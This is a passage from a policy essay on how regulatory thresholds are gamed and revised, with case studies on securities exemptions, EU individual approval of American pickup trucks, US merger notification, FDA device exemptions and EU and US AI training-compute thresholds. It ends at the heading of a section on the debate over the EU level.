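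Feng Gao, Joanna Shuang Wu and Jerold Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, compared companies below the threshold with a control group. Some of the exempt companies invested less, paid out more cash to shareholders, reduced the number of shares that outsiders held, disclosed more bad news and reported lower earnings. All of these can lower the float. Cancelling an investment also makes the company smaller, while moving shares from outsiders to insiders leaves the business unchanged. Companies calculate their float on the last business day of their second fiscal quarter, so bad news released shortly before then could be enough to keep a company under the threshold.

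Peter Iliev's *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010) measured what the duty cost by comparing companies on either side of the $75 million threshold. Some companies had held down their float to avoid the duty, so those just below the threshold could no longer be compared fairly with those just above. Iliev therefore used each company's float in 2002, before the threshold mattered for Section 404, to predict which companies would have to comply. He found that compliance roughly doubled small companies' audit fees, led them to report earnings more cautiously and, on balance, lowered their market value.

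The Japanese rule sets a fuel target and Section 404 is an annual duty on companies whose shares already trade, so neither study concerns a safety approval. But the bunching formula depends on a duty's cost, not its purpose, so producers of chemicals or vehicles probably respond in similar ways when they control the quantity being measured and can save a lot by avoiding the duty. The size of the response in these studies can't be applied to safety reviews, because a review can also delay a product or keep it off the market, which makes avoidance more attractive, while some customers will pay more for a reviewed product, which makes avoidance less attractive.

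### Importing American pickups one at a time

Individual vehicle approval lets an authority in the EU approve a single vehicle that has no type approval, such as a rare import or a home-built car. Since each application covers one vehicle, an importer can lawfully repeat the procedure for any number of identical ones. Article 45 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) lets a country exempt "a particular vehicle, whether unique or not" from EU requirements if it imposes relevant alternative requirements. By contrast, the EU's small-series approval for cars and light trucks is limited to 1,500 vehicles of one type a year.

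Individual approvals of off-road light trucks rose from 2,900 in 2019 to 6,800 in 2022, according to ETSC's *Concerns over loopholes allowing American pickup trucks* (2023). Many were Rams, made by Stellantis. Transport & Environment, a campaign group for cleaner transport, put imports of Rams at nearly 5,000 in 2023, 20% more than the year before, in *20% Increase in sales of Dodge Rams in Europe*. The German environmental group Deutsche Umwelthilfe gives a figure of about 5,200 individual approvals for 2024 in *Monster-Pick-Ups aus den USA auf deutschen Straßen*.

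Imports of three other pickups, the Ford F-150, Chevrolet Silverado and GMC Sierra 1500, grew from 157 in 2019 to about 1,700 in 2024, according to CleanTechnica's *EU Cave in on Vehicle Trade Rules Will Cost European Lives* (2025). Adding the Rams brings the 2024 total to about 6,900. Fogel (2026), in *Why American Vehicles Like The F-150 May Soon Be Unwelcome in Europe*, gives a total of about 7,000, or roughly one in 1,500 of the EU's 10.6 million new cars.

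German authorities issued about 4,700 of the 5,200 Ram approvals. Owners registered about 3,600 of those trucks in Germany and used the German approvals to register about 1,000 in the Netherlands.

Critics object mainly to the danger for people outside the truck. According to CleanTechnica, Transport & Environment argues that a Ram's bonnet is so high that the average driver cannot see a child aged nine or under standing directly in front. The group's *Letter on IVA from civil society* (2024) adds that individually approved imports escape the emissions rules that the EU tightened after carmakers were caught cheating on tests.

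The alternative requirements are supposed to make up for what the authority waives. Deutsche Umwelthilfe obtained inspection reports from several German authorities. The reports marked pedestrian protection as "not applicable" without explaining how the trucks would give equivalent protection. They also confirmed that the trucks met emissions rules, but included no measurements or test records.

American carmakers reply that the trucks already meet American standards. According to WardsAuto, their trade association, which represents General Motors, Ford and Stellantis, asked the US government in December 2025 to press the EU to halt its planned reform. The association called the current access "limited, but helpful" and objected that the draft did not accept US safety standards or California's emissions standards. It also argued that the reform would contradict an August 2025 trade agreement,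 in which the EU and the United States said they intended to recognise each other's car standards. Just Auto's *EU rules draw US automaker pushback* reports that the US ambassador to the EU made a similar objection.

The European Commission said it would add mutual recognition to both type approval and individual approval once the two sides had agreed on it. Transport & Environment pointed out that the Toyota Hilux and Ford Ranger pickups already meet the EU rules.

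The small number of trucks limits the total harm, but not the risk to a pedestrian hit by one. The carmakers' case depends on whether American standards protect people as well as European ones. If they do, the EU could accept the trucks through type approval, and importers would not need to present thousands of them as individual cases.

### The proposed reforms

The Commission proposed tighter requirements in July 2025. A year later, the EU told a World Trade Organization committee that it expected to adopt them in the second half of 2026 but had not agreed when they would take effect, according to *UE pregătește o interdicție care îi va nemulțumi pe șoferi* on the Romanian news site Realitatea.NET. Experts were considering longer transition periods for some requirements, including those on pedestrian protection and on systems that help drivers keep to speed limits. Trucks already on the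 road could remain in use.

The proposal concerns the technical requirements for EU-wide individual approval, but countries can also grant national approvals under Article 45. In August 2026 the German transport ministry drafted a limit of 300 individual approvals a year for each type of vehicle. Deutsche Umwelthilfe considers this too high, and says that nobody could check compliance because Germany has no reporting procedure or register for these approvals. The German carmakers' association, VDA, wants to keep the existing procedures for individual approvals, conversions and small series, and to avoid extra paperwork, according to its *Praktikable Regelung der neuen Fahrzeug-Genehmigungs- und Betriebs-Verordnung (FGBV)* (2026).

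The effect of such a limit depends on what counts as one type. If Germany had treated every Ram it approved in 2024 as the same type, a limit of 300 would have stopped about 94% of them. If it had treated each combination of engine, cab and chassis as a separate type, 16 combinations would have been enough to let them all in.

### Rules for adding the parts together

Regulators respond to splitting with aggregation rules, which add together units that a producer would otherwise count separately. The simplest rule adds up everything a company makes or sells in 12 months. It requires little new information, because companies already keep dated records of production and sales.

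The 12 months can be a calendar year or a rolling period. Under a calendar-year limit of 10,000 kilograms, a company can make 10,000 in December and another 10,000 in January. A rolling total prevents this, but the regulator then needs monthly or daily figures instead of one annual figure.

Another rule combines the output of companies under common control, so that a parent cannot stay under the threshold by dividing its output among subsidiaries. To apply the rule, the regulator needs to know who owns and controls each company. A company can easily list its own subsidiaries, and the regulator can punish false statements. Checking the list is harder, because ownership may run through several countries and company registers may not name the real owners.

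The definition of control also matters. If control means holding more than half the votes, an investor can own 49% of several companies and influence them all without having to combine their output. If the definition is much broader, an investment fund with stakes in two unrelated chemical makers may have to combine their output, although neither knows what the other produces. Some rules depend on purpose instead. The SEC, for example, can count the investors behind a share vehicle like the one Goldman Sachs planned for Facebook if the vehicle was meant to avoid the threshold. An official then has to find evidence of why the company chose the arrangement.

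A rule on common control does not affect independent companies that sell the same product. If each importer could bring in 300 pickups a year, 20 unrelated dealers could bring in 6,000. A shared limit across all importers would prevent this, but each dealer would need to know how many approvals the others had used. It would also favour whoever applied first, so a family bringing home one truck in November could be refused because dealers had used up the allowance by March.

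To count across importers, a regulator needs a shared register and a definition of near-identical products. A vehicle register could record each vehicle's maker, model and identification number. Pickups would add only a few thousand entries a year, but every local authority would have to report them in the same way. Outsiders also need access to check the totals. According to CarExpert's *This country is getting sued for allowing US monster pickup trucks*, Deutsche Umwelthilfe had to sue Germany's motor transport authority for permit information that the authority had refused to release.

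Carscoops compares individual approval to the US "Show or Display" exemption, which lets collectors import unusual cars that do not meet US safety standards. NHTSA generally restricts the exemption to models with a total production of 500 or fewer, and limits each imported car to 2,500 miles of driving a year. The importer has to document how many the maker built. Because the cap is on total production, NHTSA does not have to keep a running count of imports to prevent the exemption from becoming a sales channel for a mass-produced truck.

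Near-identical chemicals are harder to define. A chemist can often change a molecule slightly without changing its use, and the new version counts as a separate substance. Regulators can group chemicals by structure using only the formula, as EPA did with PFAS. Grouping them by toxicity would require the test results that the exemption waives.

A company could also divide one sale of shares into several and claim a separate exemption for each. For decades, the SEC decided whether to treat such offerings as one by asking whether they belonged to a single financing plan, involved the same class of security, happened at about the same time, brought in the same kind of payment and served the same general purpose. Companies could not always predict the answer. Since 2021, the SEC has generally treated offerings at least 30 days apart as separate, with extra conditions where a company has advertised.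 This rule is easier to apply, but it also makes it easier to plan a split, so exemptions that limit the amount raised still need a separate 12-month total.

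## How thresholds are revised

A threshold can go out of date because of inflation or new knowledge of a hazard. Inflation has greatly enlarged the group of accredited investors, for example, because the dollar thresholds have hardly changed. The right correction depends on the cause, and two causes can call for opposite corrections.

### Four reasons a threshold goes out of date

Thresholds set in money need to be adjusted for inflation. In the earlier securities example, registration cost $2 million and saved investors 4 cents per dollar raised, so it paid for itself at $50 million. If all prices double, registration costs $4 million but still saves 4 cents per dollar, so the break-even point rises to $100 million. A threshold in kilograms or patients needs no such adjustment, because the cost of a review and the money value of the harm rise together.

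Market growth pushes more products over a threshold, but this alone is no reason to raise it. A chemical that sells twice as much exposes twice as many people, so reviewing it becomes more worthwhile. Growth is a problem when it comes from new producers who each stay below the threshold, because their output then escapes review. If 20 companies each make 9,000 kilograms of the same chemical, all of them fall below a threshold of 10,000 kilograms, although they make 180,000 kilograms in total. The regulator then needs a lower threshold or a rule that counts the companies' combined output.

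Technical change can justify either lowering or raising a threshold. The threshold should fall when products become more potent, because each kilogram then does more harm, and rise when designs become safer. Cheaper testing also justifies a lower threshold, because the benefits of a review then exceed its cost for products made in smaller quantities.

New knowledge of a hazard changes what a threshold should cover, but the threshold covers the same things until regulators revise it. EPA raised the limit for its small-volume chemical exemption in 1995 because of its experience with such chemicals, and later narrowed the same exemption because of its concern about PFAS.

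Suppose prices double in the securities example and new evidence puts investors' losses at 20% instead of 10%. Inflation alone would raise the break-even point from $50 million to $100 million, and the new evidence alone would lower it to $25 million. Together they leave it at $50 million. A legislature that had tied the threshold to prices would have raised it to $100 million, twice what it should be.

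### Six methods of revision

| Method | Speed | Predictability | Who can block it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off act of the legislature | Slow, with years or decades between changes | Low before the vote, high afterwards | Either chamber, a committee or the president | Congress doubled the patient limit for humanitarian devices in 2016 |
| Automatic indexing | Every year or every few years | High, because a formula sets the level | Nobody, unless the legislature changes the law | The INVEST Act would adjust the accredited investor sums every five years |
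| Power delegated to the regulator | Months to several years | Moderate, if the regulator must publish a proposal first | The regulator, by doing nothing, or the courts | EPA raised its low volume limit tenfold in 1995 |
| Excluding a class | Fast if officials already review each application, slower as a formal rule | High, if the class has a clear definition | The regulator or the courts | EPA excluded PFAS in 2024 |
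| Replacing the measure | Slow, because the regulator must rewrite the rule around it | Low until the new rule is final | The regulator or the legislature, whichever wrote the old rule | The FAA replaced aircraft weight with stalling speed |
| Expiry with renewal | On a fixed date | The date is certain but the outcome is not | The regulator, by refusing to renew | Part 555 vehicle exemptions end after two or three years |

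Indexing adjusts a threshold only for inflation or economic growth. Excluding a class of products from the exemption suits a newly discovered hazard that affects only some products, since changing the level would tighten or loosen the rules for all of them. If the measure is a poor guide to risk, as weight was for light aircraft, no level will work well and the regulator has to replace the measure.

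The methods also differ in what happens when nobody acts. A fixed threshold stays the same, an indexed one keeps rising, and an exemption with an expiry date ends. A rule can soften that expiry, as Part 555 does by letting a car maker that applies for renewal in time continue production until NHTSA decides.

### Indexing and the US merger threshold

The best evidence on indexing thresholds and on the effects of raising them comes from merger control. Merger control aims to protect competition rather than safety, but its duty resembles a pre-market one because companies must notify the government and wait before completing a deal.

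Congress introduced the duty to report mergers in advance in the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976. Until then, officials often learned of mergers from the press, and rivals hurried to combine before anyone could object. Courts find it hard to separate companies that have already merged. When El Paso Natural Gas bought its only potential rival, the government's challenge lasted 17 years and went to the Supreme Court seven times (Stapp 2019, *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*).

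The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act exempted deals below about $10 million to $15 million. Legislators believed only very large mergers could do enough harm to deserve scrutiny, according to Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger*. An amendment that took effect in 2001 raised the threshold to $50 million and, from 2005, tied it to gross national product, the total income of a country's residents. The threshold rose from $126.4 million to $133.9 million on 17 February 2026, as Foley & Lardner's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Reporting Threshold Increases by $7.5 Million After Latest Yearly Adjustment* (2026) reports.

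GNP grows with real output as well as prices, so this index does more than correct for inflation. If prices and real output each grow by 2% a year, prices rise by about half in 20 years, while a threshold tied to GNP more than doubles. Because many markets are local, a deal of a given size can matter just as much in a larger economy, which weakens the case for raising the threshold faster than prices. If a town has two dialysis clinics and one buys the other, patients lose their only alternative.

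### What happened to the newly exempt mergers

In *Stealth Consolidation* (2019), the economist Thomas Wollmann used the 2001 increase to study what an exemption does. He compared deals that no longer had to be notified with larger deals that still did, before and after the change. Within each group, he also compared mergers between companies in the same industry with mergers between companies in different industries. Antitrust officials mostly worry about mergers between competitors, so if the exemption changed companies' behaviour, those mergers should increase only among the newly exempt deals.

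Wollmann studied more than 57,000 mergers from 1994 to 2011. When the threshold for notifying mergers rose, notifications fell by 70% and investigations of newly exempt deals fell almost to zero. Among those exempt deals, mergers between companies in the same industry rose sharply, with no such rise among larger deals. Wollmann's online appendix (2018) puts the increase at 324 mergers a year. He concludes that the duty to notify had been deterring competitors from attempting mergers that officials might have challenged.

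The result hardly changed when he left out deals above $150 million, which might have been a poor comparison group, or software companies, which accounted for about a tenth of the exempt mergers between competitors. He could not use the bunching method, because buyers like round numbers. His data included 293 deals at exactly $50 million, but only 19 between $50.05 million and $50.25 million.

Stapp accepts the study's design but objects that it cannot show harm. The study treated two companies as competitors if they had the same four-digit industry code, but a code can cover far more than a real market. Two funeral homes in different states would share a code without competing. Some of the additional mergers may also have made companies more efficient. The study also could not show whether the change let through mergers that officials would have blocked, because officials blocked only about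 13 a year before the change and 9 a year afterwards. Wollmann himself writes that his findings do not settle which threshold is best, since a higher one saves companies money and frees officials for other cases.

He examined harm in a later study of kidney dialysis. About 4,000 American dialysis clinics changed owners between 1996 and 2017, and only about half of these changes were reportable. When a reportable acquisition would have left a local market highly concentrated, the FTC made the buyer give up the clinic in up to about 90% of cases. For exempt acquisitions the figure was close to zero, even when they created a local monopoly. After exempt acquisitions that greatly increased concentration, patients' survival rate fell by 2 percentage points from 86%, and their hospitalisation rate rose by 4 points from 64%.

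Wollmann estimates that requiring notice of every dialysis merger would have produced benefits of about $2.1 billion, mostly from longer lives, and cost the government $10 million. The estimate leaves out the companies' costs, but even $100,000 in legal fees for each of the roughly 2,000 exempt ownership changes would bring the total cost to about $210 million, a tenth of the benefit.

The dialysis study is much stronger evidence of harm than the earlier one, but it covers only one industry, where the government sets most prices and clinics compete on quality. Among American hospitals, average price increases did not differ detectably between reported and unreported mergers. The case for a lower threshold is therefore strong for dialysis and uncertain elsewhere. Congress could also replace deal value as the measure, since it is a poor guide to the buyer's share of a local market. Several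 states have instead introduced separate notification rules for health care.

### Overrides for exempt medical devices

An exemption from merger notification does not make the merger legal, and officials can still challenge the deal. They seldom do, because they don't hear about most exempt deals in time. The US rules on medical devices also let officials override an exemption, in a way that depends less on their noticing a particular product.

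The FDA divides devices into three classes according to how much control they need. Makers of most devices in the middle class, class II, must file a premarket notification, known as a 510(k) after the relevant section of the law. They cannot sell the device until the FDA finds it "substantially equivalent" to one that is lawfully on the market and does not need full approval. The FDA can exempt a type of device from this duty if it decides that the notification is not necessary to assure safety and effectiveness. It generally considers four questions, which the FDA restated in a February 2026 notice:

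- whether the device has a significant history of misleading claims or inherent risks
- whether the features that make it safe and effective are well established
- whether users would notice a dangerous change before it caused harm, or the change would not materially increase the risk
- whether changes would be unlikely to move the device into a different class

These exemptions cover kinds of device rather than quantities below a level, although some have numerical conditions. The February notice proposed exempting 24 narrow categories, which the FDA calls product codes. A powered breast pump would qualify only if its suction stayed below 250 millimetres of mercury and it had no battery or wireless connection. An exempt electronic stethoscope could amplify and filter sound, but one that used an algorithm to detect heart murmurs would still need a notification.

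Every exemption also has general limits. eCFR's *Limitations of exemptions from section 510(k)* requires a maker to file a notification if its device has a different intended use from existing devices of that type or works by a different fundamental technology. For example, an exemption for a device that only health professionals have used does not cover one for the public, and an exemption for a surgical instrument that cuts with a blade does not cover one that cuts with a laser. Further limits apply to diagnostic tests, including those for cancer and for managing diabetes.

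When the FDA exempts a type of device, it relies on experience with existing models, and the limits stop the exemption from extending to models that this experience does not cover. A cap on sales would not do this, because a new laser instrument might sell no more units than the old blade. But the limits work only if the maker recognises that its device is outside them. That is easy with a laser but harder when materials or software change gradually, and the FDA receives no notification that would let it check the maker's judgment.

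### How the FDA changes the list

The FDA must publish a list of newly exempt class II device types at least once every five years, "as FDA determines appropriate", and invite comments for at least 60 days. It can also propose an individual exemption at any time, on its own initiative or in response to a petition, and must then publish a final decision within 120 days.

The most recent change followed the second route. Since 2017, the FDA had exempted certain tests that employers and insurers use to detect drugs such as amphetamine and cocaine, but not tests for federal drug-testing programmes. FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemptions from Premarket Notification* (2026) proposed on 1 May to remove that exception. FDA's *Class I and Class II Device Exemptions* lists the change, which affected 14 product codes, under 6 October 2026. That was 158 days after the proposal and more than five weeks past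 the deadline. The 24 categories from February were not yet among the completed exemptions in late October.

For certain unclassified devices, the FDA acted faster by issuing guidance that said it intended to exempt them. The guidance took effect before anyone had commented, but this meant officials would hear about mistakes only after companies had begun to rely on the new policy.

### The argument for letting regulators revise thresholds

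The case for delegating revision to a regulator has four premises.

1. Thresholds go out of date in ways that the legislature cannot predict. If it could, it would write a formula.
2. The regulator sees the evidence sooner and understands it better than the legislature does.
3. The regulator can act faster.
4. The regulator will use the power for the law's purpose, and the courts or the legislature can correct it if it does not.

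The first premise holds for new hazards and new technology but not for inflation, which a price index can track without any official's judgement.

An episode in January 2021 supports the second. The Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the FDA, proposed to exempt 83 types of class II device and one unclassified type, including a home ventilator. FDA's *Making Permanent Regulatory Flexibilities Provided During the COVID–19 Public Health Emergency* (2021), which withdrew the proposal three months later, found no evidence that the department had consulted the agency. The department had relied entirely on counts of accident reports, and for 50 of the types it had considered only reports of deaths. One type of catheter device had no reported deaths but had 52 reports of injuries and 13 of malfunctions. The counts were also a poor measure of effectiveness, since a monitor that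 gives wrong readings may lead to a bad medical decision that nobody traces back to it.

The episode also shows a risk in the fourth premise. A legislature may delegate a power to an agency because of its expertise, and the agency's political superiors may then use that power without consulting the experts. Here, the public comment period gave officials time to find the errors before the exemptions took effect.

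Critics of delegation object that it reduces legal certainty, because a company that spends four years developing a product wants to know which duties will apply at the end. Long notice periods ease this problem, and so do limits on how far the regulator can move the threshold, like the range within which EU countries once set their prospectus thresholds. A fixed threshold doesn't provide much certainty either if inflation steadily changes whom it covers.

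Industry influence is harder to deal with. A company that would save the cost of a notification has a strong reason to comment on a proposed exemption, while each patient has only a small stake in it. AdvaMed, the world's largest association of device makers, responded to the February list in *Medical Devices; Exemptions from Premarket Notification* (2026). When EPA raised its low volume limit in 1995, manufacturers persuaded it to drop a plan that would have made exemptions easier to revoke. But companies do not always want fewer duties. MedTech Dive reported that the device maker Baxter and several digital health start-ups were among those who opposed the 2021 proposal. A firm that has already paid for a review may also want its competitors to pay for one. Because companies lobby legislatures too, their influence is more a reason to make regulators publish their evidence and apply fixed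 criteria than to keep the decision in Congress.

The third premise, speed, has the weakest support, because a duty to review a threshold evidently does not ensure that anyone changes it. The FDA published its first list of class II exemptions under the 2016 law in March 2017 and did not propose another until February 2026, although it made several smaller changes in between. The SEC has never adjusted the dollar thresholds for accredited investors for inflation, although its staff recommended it, and Congress has acted little faster.

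The legislature can make a regulator's inaction less harmful by choosing what happens by default. For example, it could index a money threshold to prices and let the regulator depart from the index if it publishes reasons. The regulator would then need to act only when it had evidence about the hazard, which is where its expertise matters.

### Why exempt producers should still report

Regulators need to know what happens below a threshold to revise it, and an exemption can remove that information. In *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, Wollmann found that American companies became less willing to publish the value of their deals after 2001. By 2011, mergers without a published value had risen by nearly 50% relative to those with one. Lawyers had been warning clients that an announcement could draw officials' attention to an exempt merger. Most of the missing values he could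 infer from company accounts were between about $10 million and $100 million, so the original law would have required notice of most of these deals. His 2019 study had left out mergers without a published value, about 60% of the total, so it missed much of the effect it was meant to measure.

A regulator can try to recover the information later. In February 2020, the FTC ordered the five largest American technology companies to disclose a decade of acquisitions. Its report 18 months later revealed more than 1,000 that the companies had not previously reported, but by then the deals were complete and hard to undo.

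Regulators cannot judge a product's risk from accident reports alone, because they also need to know how many units have been sold. Ten injuries from 1,000 devices would be alarming, but ten from a million might not be. The FDA noted in 2021 that a type of device may have few reports simply because few are on the market. A short annual notice of how many units a producer has sold would supply the missing figure at little cost.

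Such notices matter most when a regulator raises a threshold, because without any reporting duty it stops receiving the data that could show the change was a mistake. A regulator that lowers a threshold gets data on the newly covered products, which will show if the change was unnecessary. EPA could count more than 600 low volume exemptions for PFAS because every company had filed a notice. The EU has no comparable count of the new chemicals below its one-tonne threshold.

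## Compute thresholds in AI law

Some AI laws impose extra duties on developers that train a model with more than a set number of arithmetic operations, called a compute threshold. The main threshold is 10²⁵ operations in the European Union and 10²⁶ in California. Few of the extra duties require developers to ask a regulator for permission.

An AI model contains a large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it responds to an input. During training, a computer compares the model's output with examples and adjusts the parameters to reduce errors. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are calculations on decimal numbers.

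### How developers estimate training compute

For most language models, a developer can estimate training compute from the size of the model and the amount of text:

C ≈ 6·P·D,

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out the corrections. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, report that a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵.

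A developer can also start from the hardware:

C = N·L·H·U,

where N is the number of chips, L is the training time in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed and U is the share of that speed the chips achieve. Meta used 16,384 chips with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, they would take about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. This difference is small compared with the tenfold gap between the EU and Californian levels, but it could determine whether a model near a threshold is covered. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow an error of up to 30%.

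### Why lawmakers chose it

The case for exempting models below a compute threshold has three premises.

1. More training compute generally produces a more able model.
2. A more able model can do more harm, because people can misuse it for more purposes and will rely on it more.
3. Regulators can learn how much compute a developer is using early on, and can check the figure.

There is good evidence for the first premise, that ability rises with training compute, at least on average. Language models predict text more accurately as training compute grows, in a regular pattern known as a scaling law. Compute is a weaker guide to a model's average score across many tests, and a poor guide to its performance on any single task. The second premise, that risk rises with ability, has less support. Erben and colleagues say the relationship between ability and large-scale risk remains poorly understood.

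Lawmakers relied heavily on the third premise. Developers reserve chips months in advance, so they can estimate a model's total training compute before the model exists. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that this makes compute a better first filter than risk estimates, tests of ability or the number of users, which regulators cannot easily measure at that stage. They would use compute only to decide which models deserve a closer look, and use evaluations to decide what safeguards each one needs.

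Outsiders could check a developer's compute figure against the records of the cloud company that rented out the chips, without seeing the model. This is harder in practice because about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and Erben and colleagues consider it unclear whether EU law lets regulators demand these records.

Training with more compute also costs more, so a compute threshold mostly affects well-funded companies. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $7 million. But each year a dollar buys about 1.35 times as much computation as it did the year before. At that rate, the same training would cost about $1.6 million after five years, and many more companies could afford it.

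Like a drone's weight, compute is a rough guide to what one model can do, but it does not limit how many people use the model. Exempting models below a compute threshold therefore makes sense only if low compute keeps the harm per user very small.

### The duties above each level

| Level | Where | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | EU | Keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content |
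| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU | Also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from cyberattacks |
| 10²⁶ operations | California | Publish a report when releasing a new model, and report critical safety incidents |
| 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million | California | Also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of certain risk assessments |
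| 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million | New York, from 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report safety incidents |

The EU's lower threshold helps identify "general-purpose" models, which can do many different tasks. Under the guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission based this threshold on eight widely used models with around a billion parameters, whose training took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. It had first proposed a different threshold, but some of the models used to set it were research projects by universities and non-profit groups.

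The Commission treats training compute above 10²³ FLOP as an indication that a model is general-purpose, but not as a strict rule. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP, and an unusually versatile model can be general-purpose even if its training took less than 10²³.

EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law classes it as a model with systemic risk, so the duties in the second row of the table apply. Erben and colleagues think that legislators probably chose this level to cover the most advanced models of the time.

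California and New York add a revenue test, which spares small companies the more expensive duties. Illinois lawmakers also combined compute with revenue. Revenue measures the firm rather than the model, and a start-up can raise enough money to train a very large model before it has many customers.

The US government was the first to use a compute threshold. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

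The EU, California and New York do not require a developer to get approval before releasing a model. In the EU, a provider (the company that puts the model on the market) must notify the Commission and assess the risks, but it does not have to wait for a reply. This is closer to the American system for cars, in which manufacturers certify their own vehicles, than to drug approval.

The Commission can still intervene. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission can also evaluate a model before release and restrict access to it, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

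Because a notice costs far less than an approval process, regulators can justify requiring it for many more models.

### What the EU counts

EU law counts a model's cumulative compute. Under the guidelines, the total includes all compute that contributes to the model's abilities, such as the main training run (pre-training) and later fine-tuning. Whatever the provider does to a model after the main run begins counts as work on the same model, so releasing a new version does not restart the count. If the main run takes 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and later training takes 3 × 10²⁴, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold.

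Providers must also count the compute they use to generate synthetic data, training material produced by an AI model. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100. It does not count the compute used to generate synthetic data that anyone can download, because such data may be indistinguishable from other public text.

AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the game of Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to choose each practice move and only about 10¹¹ to learn from it, according to Erben and colleagues. A rule that counted only the learning step would have left out more than 99% of the compute.

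The guidelines exclude the compute used for safety tests, failed experiments and training a larger "parent" model whose outputs a smaller model learns to imitate. Because the parent's training is excluded, the smaller model may be more capable than its own compute suggests.

Researchers disagree about which training compute should count toward a threshold. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, because scaling laws describe its effects and later training usually added only about 1% more compute. At least one prominent model since then, DeepSeek-R1, used about 20% of its training compute after the main run. Erben and colleagues would count more than Heim and Koessler but less than the Commission. If a developer combined ten models that each took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest, for 10²⁵ FLOP, whereas the Commission's guidelines would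 add all ten, for 10²⁶.

A company that modifies another company's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the model's original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the cut-off is 10²⁵ FLOP. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the cut-off is a third of the relevant threshold. The Commission expects few modifications to be this large at present.

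One experiment suggests that a one-third threshold may be too high to catch every important change. Researchers raised a small model's score on a standard mathematics test from 45% to 68% with extra training that used about 2% of the original compute. This shows that ability can change a great deal with little additional compute, though one test score does not measure danger.

### Notification and rebuttal

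A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ FLOP or learning that the model will reach it. The guidelines tell providers to estimate the total before the main run starts, since they have planned the training and allocated the chips by then. Training usually takes two to six months, so the Commission can learn about a model well before its release. There is nothing to test at that stage, so Erben and colleagues recommend a more detailed notice when training ends.

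The provider can argue in its notification that the model does not present systemic risk despite its compute. It must supply the evidence, such as actual or predicted test results showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. It cannot rely on the model's safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses risks that the provider must manage.

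The extra duties still apply while the Commission considers the provider's argument. They end if the Commission accepts it, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk because of its abilities or reach.

### Drift in both directions

Since 2018, the training compute of notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year. If the largest training runs grow at that rate, they go from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP in about 1.4 to 1.7 years. A threshold fixed at 10²⁵ FLOP may at first cover only the largest models, but in less than two years it would also cover models trained with a tenth of the largest models' compute.

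Better methods and data let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute required falls by two-thirds each year, a model that once took 10²⁵ FLOP to train would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ two years later. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would then exempt new models that are as capable as the ones it was written to cover.

This second rate is much less certain. In a 2024 study, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute language models need to reach a given performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold improvement each year (range 1.8 to 5.3). After two years, an ability that once took 10²⁵ FLOP could take anywhere from 3.6 × 10²³ to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Better estimates would require repeated training at the largest scale, which Erben and colleagues call prohibitively expensive.

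The right correction depends on the threshold's purpose. To keep covering only the most advanced models, lawmakers would need to raise it as the largest training runs grow, to between 1.6 × 10²⁶ and 2.5 × 10²⁶ after two years. They would need to lower it to about 1.1 × 10²⁴ to keep covering a fixed level of ability. The top of the raised range is about 225 times the lowered threshold.

EU law appears to target the most advanced models. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with them, and the guidelines say this standard will change over time. A law against a particular danger, such as help with making a biological weapon, would need a fixed standard, because a model that can give such help does not become safer when a better one appears. The danger may still fall if society develops defences, which would be a reason to raise the threshold.

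Raising a compute threshold after training methods have improved exempts more capable models than the same increase would have before. If methods have become nine times more efficient, a model trained with just under 10²⁶ FLOP matches one that would have taken almost 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP with the old methods. Raising the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP would then exempt models with almost 90 times the original threshold in "effective compute" (compute adjusted for efficiency).

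### The debate over the EU level

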